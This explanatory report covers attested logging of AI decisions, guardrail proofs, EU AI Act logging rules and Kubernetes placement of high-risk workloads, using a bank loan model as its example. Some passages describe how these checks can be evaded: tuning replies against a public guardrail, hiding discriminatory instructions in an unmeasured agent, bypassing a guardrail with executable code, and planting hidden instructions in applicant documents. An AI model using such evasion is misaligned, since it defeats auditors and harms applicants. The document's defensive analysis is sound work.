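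The researchers kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of what passed to and from the model, and used it to check whether anything was missing from the harness's record or had been made up. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI models that read the records without the ledger did much worse. One flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, and another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones.

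For the bank, the second record could come from the web gateway that receives applications. A mismatch would still need investigation, because it could have several causes. In Zhao's email case, the agent might have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the agent's account. Investigators could settle which happened only if the gateway recorded which program sent each message.

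### Putting the logger in the only path

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a logging proxy that sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The proxy compares every call with a signed mandate, which lists the permitted tools and limits such as a maximum payment. It then allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval, and logs the outcome. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity. As long as that holds, no call can reach a tool without passing through the logger.

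Mandato's log is complete only if every payment goes through the proxy, and the bank controls whether that happens. If an administrator lets another program connect directly to the payment system, that program's payments will be missing from the log. The bank also runs the proxy, and Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamped checkpoint. Shorter intervals between checkpoints or a co-signer would reduce this risk. Attestation could also help if it covered both the proxy and the settings that make the tool servers reject all other connections.

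A tool proxy also misses anything the model does without calling a tool. If the bank ran the loan model twice on one application and discarded the approval, the discarded run might not have called a tool. Catching it would require a logger between the bank's software and the model, which is one of the places where Dai and colleagues put their ledger.

Mandato is still under construction. Racioppi plans to restart the proxy and interrupt its services, then check that every call that reaches the tool servers has a log entry. The target is 100%, but there are no results yet.

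### Integrity and coverage

A log can contain every observation the program made and still cover only part of what the auditor wants to know about. Ghanem and Al-Bander separate integrity (who could have altered a record) from coverage (what the record is about). The 82 possibly partial readings they cite, out of 3,413 web addresses, come from a study by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, the company that ran the monitoring. Eight of the 82 looked longer than the tool's size limit only because the tool had cut off compressed files and then expanded what was left.

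In Hillier's other measurement, 298 pages changed between readings, and 294 of them kept exactly the same length. A monitor that compared only lengths would have missed the changes to those 294 pages.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to carry a statement of its completion, population and exclusions, which they call its declared scope. They keep this separate from the evidence grade because someone can tamper with a complete reading, and attested hardware can sign a partial one. A record with no declared scope can support conclusions only about what the system observed. The audit report should also give the share of important records that declare their scope.

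The bank's declaration for March might list 914 online applications, of which the system decided 900 and staff decided 14 by hand. The declaration is still the bank's own statement, but it is specific enough for an auditor to test. If the web gateway counted 931 applications that month, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 17.

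## Attested records of AI runs and what tests of them found

Even with an entry for every application in March, the bank's log would be of little use if the entries gave only a model name and the word "refused". The name is just a label, and the logging code kept writing the old one after the February swap. An attested record replaces such labels with hashes, which the attested program computes from the files and text it actually uses.

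### What a record has to name

The record needs hashes of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the input, the output, the lending policy and the system instructions (the standing text that tells a language model how to behave). It also needs a measurement of the software and a timestamp. Without a hash of the system instructions, the bank could tell an approved model to refuse everyone from a particular town, and the hashes would not reveal it. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore signs a fixed set of instructions together with the model, inputs and output.

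Less obvious settings also affect the answer. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, include a hash of the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model reads, and for a chat they include the earlier messages. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) adds the version of the software that runs the model and the precision of the stored weights. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so repeating a run may also require the random seed. *EigenAI* (2026) records the seed, the GPU type and the driver, and can add a Merkle root that covers any outside documents or tool results in the prompt.

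In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) proposes a record format that, when staff overrule the system, requires the original output, the new output, who changed it, why and when. Facts learned later, such as whether a borrower repaid, go into a linked record, because editing the original would break the hash chain. Solozobov also notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The loan auditor arrives after a year, so the bank would have to keep its records longer than that.

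The March refusal might produce a record. The processor signs a report containing a hash of that record, but some fields are better supported than others.

| Field | Content for the March refusal | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Launch measurement of the virtual machine | The processor measured it |
| Firmware | Version numbers | The processor reported them |
| GPU | Nvidia's signed report | The GPU measured its own firmware |
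| Model | Hashes of the weights and tokenizer | The program hashed the files as it loaded them |
| Instructions and policy | Hashes of the system instructions and lending policy | The program hashed the text it used |
| Application | Hash of the application | The program hashed what it received |
| Credit report | Hash of the credit agency's reply | The program hashed what it received |
| Output | Hash of "refused" and the reason code | The program hashed the model's answer |
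| Time | 10:00:20 on the day of the refusal | An outside time authority signed it |

The hardware attests to the software, firmware and GPU fields. It includes the other fields without checking them, so they are only as reliable as the program that supplied them. If the program copied the model's hash from a settings file, the February swap would go undetected even on genuine hardware. The policy's hash shows which text the program used, but not whether the bank's board had approved it.

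Applicants can hide instructions in the documents they submit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a system that keeps two hashes, one of the original file and one of a cleaned version without hidden text or metadata, along with a report of anything suspicious. The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so a bank that deleted a paragraph at this stage would still get a valid record of the shortened text. To detect the deletion, the auditor has to clean the original again and compare the hashes.

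Hashes can also reveal private information. Solozobov recommends hashing personal data, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. But anyone who sees the hash of a loan decision can hash "approved" and "refused" and see which one matches. The program can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the decision before hashing it, and giving that value only to the applicant and the auditor.

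### Laminator and evidence about a model

In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) ran small models inside Intel's SGX and produced signed statements about the make-up of the training data, how the model was trained, its accuracy on a test set, and individual predictions. The models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which is similar to a lending decision.

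Laminator hashes each file while reading it into protected memory, so nobody can swap the file between the check and its use. The program then runs, hashes the result and requests a signed report. The verifier keeps a list of what each program may certify, so a program approved for counting the women in a dataset can't certify accuracy.

Attestation added almost no time to long jobs. Training the larger of two film-review classifiers took about 59 hours, and attestation added 0.12 seconds. For the smallest model, however, a single prediction took 0.75 milliseconds and attestation added 29.67 milliseconds. When the program attested a signing key once and used it for every prediction, the added time fell to 0.88 milliseconds, which was still longer than the prediction itself, though a loan applicant would not notice either delay.

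A statement about a model can also support a claim about one decision, if both contain the same model hash. Duddu and colleagues define a fairness statement that could work this way. For two groups of applicants, A and B, it reports

gap = |P(refused | A) − P(refused | B)|

If the model refuses 30% of the women in a test set and 24% of the men, the gap is 0.06. The signed statement contains this figure and the hashes of the model and the test data. If the March record has the same model hash, the auditor knows that the model that produced the refusal had a gap of 0.06 on that data. The bank might have chosen test data that made the gap look small, so Duddu and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the dataset.

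PAL\*M extends the approach to language models, using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Answering one question with the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, took 14.5 seconds without the attested record and 43.3 seconds with it. Hashing the 15 GB model took most of the extra time, while producing the hardware evidence took less than a second. For a session of 50 prompts, the record added only 13% to the total time, which rose from 227 to 256 seconds, because the program hashed the model once for the whole session. The paper reports about 11% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. The comparison runs also used TDX, so these figures exclude the overhead of running inside a TEE.

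Training data raises a separate difficulty, because it is often too large for protected memory and training programs read it in random order. An ordinary hash chain would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead converts each record *d*, joined with its position in the dataset, into a number and multiplies the numbers:

digest = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*

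where *q* is a large prime. If three records convert to 3, 5 and 7 and *q* is 11, the product is 105 and the digest is 6, whatever the order. Including the position exposes anyone who moves records around on the disk. With this method, training GPT-2, a small language model, on a collection of books took 425 minutes instead of 401.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing. In a presentation on both systems, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan adds that the tests used a single CPU and GPU, and that the guarantees are uncertain if someone attacks the program while it runs, as the intruder did in the bank's web software.

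### Attestable Audits and a single evaluation

An AI company may not want to show its model to an auditor, and the auditor may not want to show the company the test questions, in case it trains the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let a TEE run the test without either party seeing the other's material:

1. The company and the auditor check the TEE's attestation, then use the public key in it to encrypt the model, the test code and the questions.
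2. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, so the test code cannot tamper with the rest of the program.
3. The TEE signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes it in a public log.

Before a model serves customers, the TEE also checks that the model's hash matches that of the audited one. It then signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

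The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the model ran on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B to four bits per weight to fit it in memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but this matches the cost of a CPU without the enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the CPU's cost, and most of the difference came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

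The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The TEE can attest that the compressed model was made from the uncompressed one, and Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the original. The gap in scores is a reason to be careful with that approximation. A bank should get an audit of the version that decides on loans, even if it costs more.

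Everyone who relies on the prototype's results also has to trust Amazon, which supplies the hardware and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which one to trust. But a flaw in any one of the TEEs could leak the model or the test questions.

### Proof-of-guardrail and each response

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's messages or actions against safety rules. A developer could advertise one and never switch it on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a public guardrail in a wrapper program inside a TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper before the developer loads a private agent into it, and all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail. For each response, the wrapper requests a signed report that contains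 a hash of the user's message and the reply. Users can check the guardrail without seeing the agent by comparing the measurement with the published code.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The hourly cost rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents because the enclave needs a larger machine to hold the whole guardrail program in memory.

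The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside services. The measured code shows which services the wrapper called but not what those services ran, so the record can't include a hash of either model's weights. The version that Jin and colleagues demonstrated on Telegram also left the user's message out of the hash, so someone could present an attested "Yes, that is safe" as the answer to another question. This would be a serious flaw for a bank, since an attested "refused" could be presented as the decision on any application.

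*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) records an agent's actions as well as its replies. The system is for regulators who want to test AI before its release. For each request, it lists the tools the agent should call, the system functions it may use and the regulations that apply. A monitor compares every action with this list, blocks anything that doesn't match, and adds the action and its verdict to an attested graph. On Intel TDX and an H100, attestation added less than 1% to the running time. The monitor asks a language model whether each action complies with the regulations, so an "allow" verdict shows that the model found no violation, though a court might find one.

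### From one test to every live decision

The systems differ most in what their evidence is about.

| Evidence | What the loan auditor could conclude | What the auditor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A fairness statement as defined by Duddu and colleagues | This model had a gap of 0.06 on this dataset | Whether the bank used this model in March |
| An audit result from Schnabl and colleagues | This model got this score on these tests | Whether the bank used this model in March |
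| A guardrail proof from Jin and colleagues | The published guardrail checked this reply | Which model and instructions produced the reply |
| An inference record from Chantasantitam and colleagues | This model gave this output for this input | Whether the model is any good, and whether the input was true |

An inference record comes closest to what the auditor wants, but it is the hardest to produce continuously. If the bank hashed a 15 GB model for every application, each decision would take almost half a minute longer. It could instead hash the weights once, keep them in protected memory and sign each decision with an attested key. The auditor would then rely on the program to detect when it loaded a different model.

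Solozobov suggests keeping full records for high-stakes decisions and lighter ones for the rest. The ten fields required in every record include the output, the time and the link to the previous record, but not the model or the input. If the bank's software classed a small loan as low-risk, the auditor might find no model hash in the record of the refusal. The bank therefore has to predict which decisions people are likely to challenge.

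An audit result applies to one model hash, and changing a single weight changes the hash, even if the model behaves as before. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the TEE would refuse to load the updated model under the old result. A bank that updates its model every week would have to repeat the audit every week or explain to the auditor why the old result still applies. Someone also has to review each new version of the measured program.

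A large service may run several models on many machines and use a router to send each question to a suitable model. Asokan lists such routers as an open problem because the record would also have to cover the router's choice. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that attestation depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It proposes cryptographic proofs instead, which don't rely on the chip's maker but have so far required far more computation.

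*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI in use, found no vendor offering a hardware-backed certificate for each output. Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning and Google has a similar feature, but neither ties the final answer to the input, the weights and the TEE. The research prototypes show that such certificates are possible on one machine, but a bank that wanted them now would probably have to build much of the system itself.

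### A valid record of a wrong decision

The larger of Laminator's two census models was right 81% of the time, but Laminator could issue a valid attestation for each of the model's predictions, including the 19% that were wrong. Duddu and colleagues say that attestation guarantees which computations took place, not that they were correct. For example, if a developer claims to have trained a model with a privacy technique, attestation can confirm that the training used the technique's code but not that the code works.

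Morrison, speaking for the start-up EQTY Lab in the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, says the company's certificates add "proof of governance, correctness, and computation" for about 10% of the computing cost. But the certificates described in the talk cover the data, the code, where it ran and who ran it. They don't show that a decision was correct, so a bank could have such a certificate for a refusal that was plainly a mistake.

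Attestation can prove that a guardrail, a program that checks an AI model, was run. The proof is the same whether the guardrail was right or wrong, so its value depends on the guardrail's accuracy. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Loki, a fact-checking program, caught 81% of false statements. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test replies against it until harmful ones get through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety.

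A larger gap is that the measurement doesn't cover the private agent inside the wrapper, because the TEE measured the wrapper before the bank loaded the agent. Suppose the agent has hidden instructions to refuse anyone over 60 and give "insufficient income" as the reason. The refusal is polite and contains nothing that a safety filter would stop, so the guardrail passes it and the proof is valid. The bank could keep the agent private but have the wrapper add the agent's hash to each record. An auditor with legal authority could later demand the agent that matches the hash and read its instructions.

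If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might also bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, not executable code. That would make the wrapper safer but rule out agents that need their own software.

Wrong information from outside the TEE can also lead a sound program to a wrong decision, as the incorrect income figure did. Suppose a credit agency confuses the applicant with someone of the same name and reports a large unpaid debt. If the measured program checked the agency's certificate when it connected, the auditor can at least rule out that the bank faked the reply. The mistake would then be the agency's, and the hash of its reply would help prove it.

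Even with good information, the record may not explain the refusal. If the bank used fixed rules, Solozobov's format could list each rule applied, and the auditor could check the refusal against the lending policy line by line. For a neural network, which has no such list, Solozobov says the record can show what the model was authorised to decide but not how it reached its answer.

A valid record of a wrong decision can still help the person harmed by the decision. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could take an attested reply to a regulator to show that an audit had missed something. The loan applicant could do the same with the attested refusal, and the bank would find it hard to blame another model or a corrupted log. If the bank had kept the model, the auditor could rerun it with the correct credit report to see whether the decision changed.

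## Choosing high-risk workloads and scheduling them on verified machines

An attested record is useful after a decision has gone wrong. A bank can also use attestation earlier, by running its loan model only on verified machines. If only some of its servers can pass the check, the bank has to decide which workloads to run on them. A workload is a program, or group of programs, started on a server as one job.

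### What the law counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act partly answers this question by classifying AI systems mainly by their intended use and listing high-risk uses in its Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include recruitment, education, pricing for life and health insurance, and creditworthiness assessment, so they cover a system that decides on personal loans. If the bank used one language model both to write advertisements and to assess applicants, only the second use would be high-risk, and nobody could tell the two uses apart by inspecting the model's files.

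*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines software that ranks job applicants. Such software is high-risk even though recruiters make the final choice. A company that builds such a system on someone else's general-purpose model has to ensure that the system complies. A bank that built its loan system on a purchased model would be in the same position, even if the supplier told it little about how the model works.

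Sorting workloads by autonomy would give a different result. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare an agent that matches invoices without human approval to a classifier that scores applications for a person to decide. They consider an ordinary model audit sufficient for the classifier. But the AI Act treats that classifier as high-risk if it scores loan applicants. A bank that sorted by autonomy alone might reserve its verified machines for the invoice agent and run the loan model elsewhere.

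The provider, the organisation that develops the system, classifies it first. A system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only sorts incoming documents. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring model would rarely qualify. Providers who rely on the exception must document their reasoning and register the system before putting it into use. A 2026 amendment, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

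A bank could also reasonably use verified machines to protect workloads that the law does not class as high-risk. For example, Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but a fraudster who could read such a model might learn how to evade detection.

### What the law requires of logs and machines

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 12 does not require signatures, hash chains or any other protection against tampering, so a plain text file that the bank's administrators can edit could meet its wording. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but mainly against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter the system, not against the bank itself.

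Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may help an auditor who arrives a year after a refusal.

None of these duties applies to the bank yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The law's list of changes does not include Articles 12, 19 or 26, so the logging rules in them stay the same. According to Legal 500, the new dates apply regardless of when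 the standards appear.

The high-risk rules will cover a system put into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the bank's loan system is in service before then, replacing its model later might count as such a change. Attested records of the model's hash would help show whether the bank had replaced it, though the law does not require them.

Nothing in the EU AI Act requires attested hardware. The European Commission has yet to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, and those guidelines or the coming standards could recommend it. British guidance is no more specific. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI calls for logs that make a system auditable but does not specify how much a log proves. For now, a bank that reserves verified machines for its loan model does so by choice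 or because a customer or insurer requires it.

### Trusted compute pools

The usual method of placing workloads on verified machines is older than the AI Act. In NIST IR 8320A, a report from June 2021, Bartock and colleagues describe a prototype for containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. It works in six steps:

1. A server starts, and its TPM stores measurements of the firmware and operating system.
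2. The server sends a signed quote to a trust authority, which acts as the verifier.
3. The authority checks the signature and hashes, and passes the result to a management server.
4. The management server applies the security policy that the user has chosen for the workload.
5. Workloads that need trusted infrastructure start only on servers that have passed.
6. The system checks every server again at regular intervals.

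The servers that pass form a trusted compute pool. A server that fails can still start and do ordinary work, but it gets no sensitive workloads. This is less strict than Secure Boot, and it lets the bank keep using older servers for less important work.

The prototype can also sort servers by asset tag, a short description assigned by an administrator, such as the server's country. The TPM stores a hash of the tag, and the server adds this hash to its measurements at startup. A policy can then require a server that has passed attestation and is tagged as being in Germany. The TPM makes it harder to change the tag unnoticed, but the original tag is accurate only if the administrator entered the correct information. The tag is therefore weaker evidence of location than a cloud provider's independent certificate.

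The reference values have a similar weakness. The management software compares each server with measurements taken when the server was in "pristine condition". If someone altered a server before that measurement, the altered state would become the reference, and the server would pass every later check. Using reference values from the firmware's supplier would avoid this.

Bartock and colleagues suggest checking servers frequently, for instance every five minutes, and their dashboard shows when each result expires. They acknowledge that frequent checks will not stop attacks from succeeding, but the checks should reveal unauthorised changes sooner and keep new sensitive workloads off the affected server. When a server fails a check, the software can send an alert, and an administrator can remotely switch the server off or reinstall its firmware or operating system. The prototype had only two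 servers for workloads, so it shows how the parts fit together but not how they would perform in a large data centre. In a 2022 sequel, Bartock and colleagues also encrypt the workload and release the key only to trusted servers.

### The same method in Kubernetes

Most organisations that run containers on many machines use Kubernetes, an open-source system that the 2021 prototype also used. Kubernetes can attach labels to machines and workloads. A label is a name with a value, such as "region = eu". With attestation, placing a workload takes six steps:

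1. An attestation service challenges each machine, checks the evidence, and adds the label "attested = yes" to those that pass.
2. A developer asks Kubernetes to start a workload, and Kubernetes checks that the developer has permission.
3. Admission control, the step that accepts, alters or rejects requests, adds a rule that the workload may run only on machines with that label. It can also demand that the developer include the rule.
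4. Kubernetes stores the accepted request.
5. The scheduler rules out machines without the label and chooses among the others, for example by how much memory they have free.
6. A program on the chosen machine starts the workload.

The scheduler compares two pieces of text and never examines an attestation quote or a certificate, so it can work quickly and needs no changes. This also lets anyone who can label a machine "attested = yes" get sensitive workloads sent there.

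A bank's policy for admission control might look like this in plain English:

```
For every request to start a workload:
1. If it has no "risk" label, reject it.
2. If risk = high and it has no "attested" rule,
   add the rule "attested = yes".
3. If risk = high and its "attested" rule has any other value,
   reject it.
4. Otherwise, accept it.
```

The policy would treat five requests as follows:

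| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Loan model, risk = high, no placement rule | Accepted with the rule added, and runs on a verified machine |
| Loan model, risk = high, rule "attested = no" | Rejected |
| Loan model, no risk label | Rejected |
| Canteen menu assistant, risk = low | Accepted, and runs on any machine |
| Loan model, risk = low | Accepted, and runs on any machine |

### When the owner picks the wrong label

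In the last row, the policy works as written, but the loan model has the wrong label and runs on an unchecked server. A developer might have copied the label from a test version, or a team might have chosen it to avoid waiting for a verified machine. Nothing crashes and nobody gets a warning. Applicants' data passes through a server whose software may have been altered, and the system is still legally high-risk regardless of its label.

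If only an attested program on a verified machine can obtain a log-signing key, the mislabelled loan model will produce decision log entries without valid evidence. An auditor who checks the evidence for each entry will notice the mistake, but possibly not until a year later. The bank would find out much sooner if the loan program refused to make decisions until it had an attested key.

Labeling low-risk work "high" is less dangerous than labeling high-risk work "low", but it can waste verified machines. If every team labels its work "high" to be safe, the canteen assistant will occupy machines that the loan model needs. Managers may then press for a looser policy.

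Admission control cannot correct either mistake by itself, because it cannot determine what the program is for. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes this limit of policy software in general. Such software can compare recorded fields, such as a model's name and a list of approved models, but it cannot determine whether a change to a program meets a requirement written in prose. Admission control likewise cannot determine whether a program assesses creditworthiness.

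Kainan and Hershman describe a design in which each change that AI agents make to software comes with a signed record of how the agents produced it, who is accountable for it and who, if anyone, reviewed it. A gate outside the agents' control checks the record before the software goes into use, and blocks the software if the record is missing. Kainan and Hershman report no results from a working system. A bank could use such a gate to require a signed risk classification for every workload, naming the person who chose "low" and the colleague who agreed. People may take more care over a classification they have to sign, though it can still be wrong.

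The bank could also take the choice away from developers. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which are separate areas for different teams or purposes. An administrator could classify everything in the lending namespace as high-risk and let the credit database accept connections only from there. A loan model started elsewhere with a "low" label could not get the credit data it needs. This ties the classification to what the program does, as the law does. The restriction fails if a developer copies the data out of the database first.

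An auditor can compare the labels with other records. If the bank has told the authorities that a system assesses creditworthiness, but the cluster's records show it running with the label "low", either the label or the bank's statement is wrong.

### Testing rules that the cluster adds

Without admission control, developers have to write the placement rule into every request. If they forget, they get no error message, because by default Kubernetes can run a workload without a placement rule on any machine. Developers can require a machine label, state a preference that the scheduler may ignore, or rely on machines configured to repel certain workloads. The syntax is awkward, and it is easy to write a preference where a requirement was needed.

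In *Secure Kubernetes Workload Deployment with Automated Enforcement of Cluster-Defined Policies*, Rossi, Facchinetti and colleagues tested a way to move this task from developers to the cluster. Developers add a simple label that describes the workload, and the open-source tool Gatekeeper turns it into the detailed rule. Gatekeeper adds any missing rule, then checks the result. If the developer has written a wrong rule, it rejects the request with an explanation.

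The researchers tried three kinds of policy. One kept European data on machines in the EU, and another gave each tenant of a shared cluster separate machines. The third copied a Google practice of keeping sensitive workloads away from untrusted ones, and is the closest to what the bank needs. They submitted several requests for each policy on a small cluster with five machines for workloads. Gatekeeper did not change unrelated requests or existing rules, added the missing rules, and rejected requests whose rules were absent or wrong at the final check. The researchers found no deviations from the intended behaviour. The test covered ordinary mistakes but not deliberate attempts to get around the policy.

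To measure the delay, they simulated a cluster of 1,000 machines on one server. Adding and checking the rules took between 1 and 2 milliseconds. The extra rules also slowed down the scheduler in some cases:

| European data policy | Typical request | Slowest 1% of requests take at least |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling without the policy | 0.51 ms | 1.70 ms |
| Adding and checking the rule | 1.00 ms | 1.98 ms |
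| Scheduling with the rule | 0.58 ms | 4.30 ms |

In the worst case that Rossi and colleagues report, the policy added 4.58 milliseconds (1.98 plus 4.30, minus 1.70). They attribute the slow requests to an uneven division of machines between groups. A delay of this size would not noticeably affect a loan model that takes seconds or minutes to load and then runs for days.

They also compared placement on separate machines with sandboxing, which puts an extra barrier around each container so that sensitive and untrusted workloads can share a machine. With the web server Nginx, the slowest 1% of requests took about 11 times as long in one sandbox and 18 times as long in another. The databases MongoDB and Redis were less affected, losing at most 44% of their throughput. These figures favour separate machines but leave out the cost of machines that stand idle because only one kind of workload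 may use them. Rossi and colleagues warn that too many categories will waste capacity. The bank might want both sandboxing and attestation, because a sandbox protects the machine from a hostile container and attestation helps protect the container from an altered machine.

None of these tests involved attestation. Rossi and colleagues assumed that the machines' labels were correct and tested only whether workloads were placed according to them, so an altered machine labelled "attested = yes" would have received workloads just as an unaltered one did. Their results are good evidence that a cluster can add the rule with little overhead when developers forget it.

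Gatekeeper can also become unavailable. The administrator must choose in advance whether Kubernetes then rejects all new requests, which halts legitimate work, or accepts them unchecked. If a bank chose the second option, a brief fault could let its loan models run on ordinary machines. Rossi and colleagues plan to try writing the rules in a language that Kubernetes evaluates itself, so that checking them would not depend on a separate program.

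### Labels that are false or out of date

Each Kubernetes machine runs a program that registers it with the cluster and can set many of its labels. An intruder who controlled a server could use this program to add "attested = yes", and the scheduler would send loan models there even though the server had never passed a check. Kubernetes has a safeguard that stops machines from setting labels whose names begin with a reserved prefix. It would not protect the plain name "attested" in the example policy, so the attestation service should use a name with the reserved prefix. The administrator also has to make sure that the safeguard is on.

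Rossi and colleagues suggest keeping labels accurate with tools that detect a machine's hardware features and label it automatically. This prevents clerical errors, such as a label for a GPU that someone has removed. But the detection runs on the same machine it labels, so an intruder there could make it report whatever the policy requires. The attestation label therefore has to come from a service that runs on another machine and has checked signed evidence.

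Administrators and their automated tools usually have permission to write labels too. If the bank's auditor wants to rely on placement, the bank should limit this permission to the attestation service and record every change. Even then, whoever controls the cluster can grant the permission again.

Kubernetes labels also don't expire, so if the attestation service crashes at noon, every machine that passed at 11:55 will still have its label at midnight. The service could write the time of the last successful check as a number in a second label, and admission control could require a recent time. A simpler solution is a separate program that removes any label older than, say, ten minutes. The bank would then run out of eligible machines during a long fault, which is inconvenient but safer than using machines that haven't been checked recently.

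Removing the label affects only new workloads, because Kubernetes applies the ordinary placement rules when it chooses a machine and ignores later label changes. If a server fails its check at 10:05, a loan model that started there at 9:00 will keep running. To move it, the attestation service can add a taint, a mark that repels workloads, to the server. The strictest type also evicts running workloads, unless they are configured to tolerate it. Admission control should therefore reject loan workloads configured that way.

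Eviction interrupts the loan system, unnecessarily if the failed check was a false alarm. A compromised server might also keep running the workload after receiving the order to stop, and eviction cannot recover data that an intruder has already copied.

Policy changes raise a similar problem. Suppose the bank decides in June that its overdraft model is high-risk as well. The new rule will apply the next time someone starts that model, but copies already running will stay where they are. Administrators have to move those copies, although Rossi and colleagues note that Gatekeeper can search for running workloads that break a new rule.

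Machines sometimes change groups too. A server that has run untrusted software for months may still have something harmful on it after its workloads are removed. Rossi and colleagues recommend cleaning the machine thoroughly and checking its integrity before it joins the verified pool. A restart followed by a new attestation would cover the firmware and operating system, but the bank would also have to erase the disks or measure the files on them.

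### A machine that turns bad between checks

Even with accurate labels, a machine can change just after it passes. Suppose the bank has 100 verified machines, checks each of them every five minutes, and places 20 workloads a minute, spread evenly. If an intruder alters one machine immediately after its check, the number of new workloads it can expect before the next one is

20 workloads a minute × 5 minutes ÷ 100 machines = 1

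This is an average. If the scheduler picked machines at random, the altered machine would get at least one workload with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and would sometimes get several. An intruder who altered the machine at a random moment would have an average of two and a half minutes before the next check, and the machine would receive half a workload on average in that time.

More frequent checks reduce the exposure but create more work for the verifier:

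| Time between checks of each machine | Checks a minute for all 100 machines | New workloads expected on the altered machine | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 minute | 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 30 seconds | 200 | 0.1 | 10% |

Assuming an even spread understates how many workloads the altered machine could receive. If only 20 of the 100 machines were verified and all the workloads were high-risk, it would receive five new workloads in five minutes on average. Schedulers also tend to choose machines with free capacity. An intruder who restarts a server to load an altered kernel leaves it empty, which makes the scheduler more likely to choose it. If the old label were still in place, the server could receive far more than an even share. The attestation service should remove the label whenever a machine restarts and restore it only after a new check.

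Workloads already running may be a bigger concern. If each lasts an hour, the cluster has 20 × 60 = 1,200 running at any time, or 12 on each machine. An intruder who takes over a machine without restarting it could therefore reach 12 existing workloads at once, compared with one new arrival over the next five minutes.

The bank could instead check the chosen machine just before each placement. With 20 placements a minute, this would take 20 checks a minute, the same rate as checking all 100 machines every five minutes. It would nearly eliminate the risk to new workloads, though each workload would have to wait for its check and the scheduler would need an extension. It would do little for workloads already running, since machines that received no new work would go unchecked. A bank with long-running loan models would still need the regular checks.

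These figures assume the next check detects the change. If an intruder altered a running program only in memory, the machine would keep its label and go on receiving about 12 new workloads an hour, or 288 a day, until someone found the change another way.

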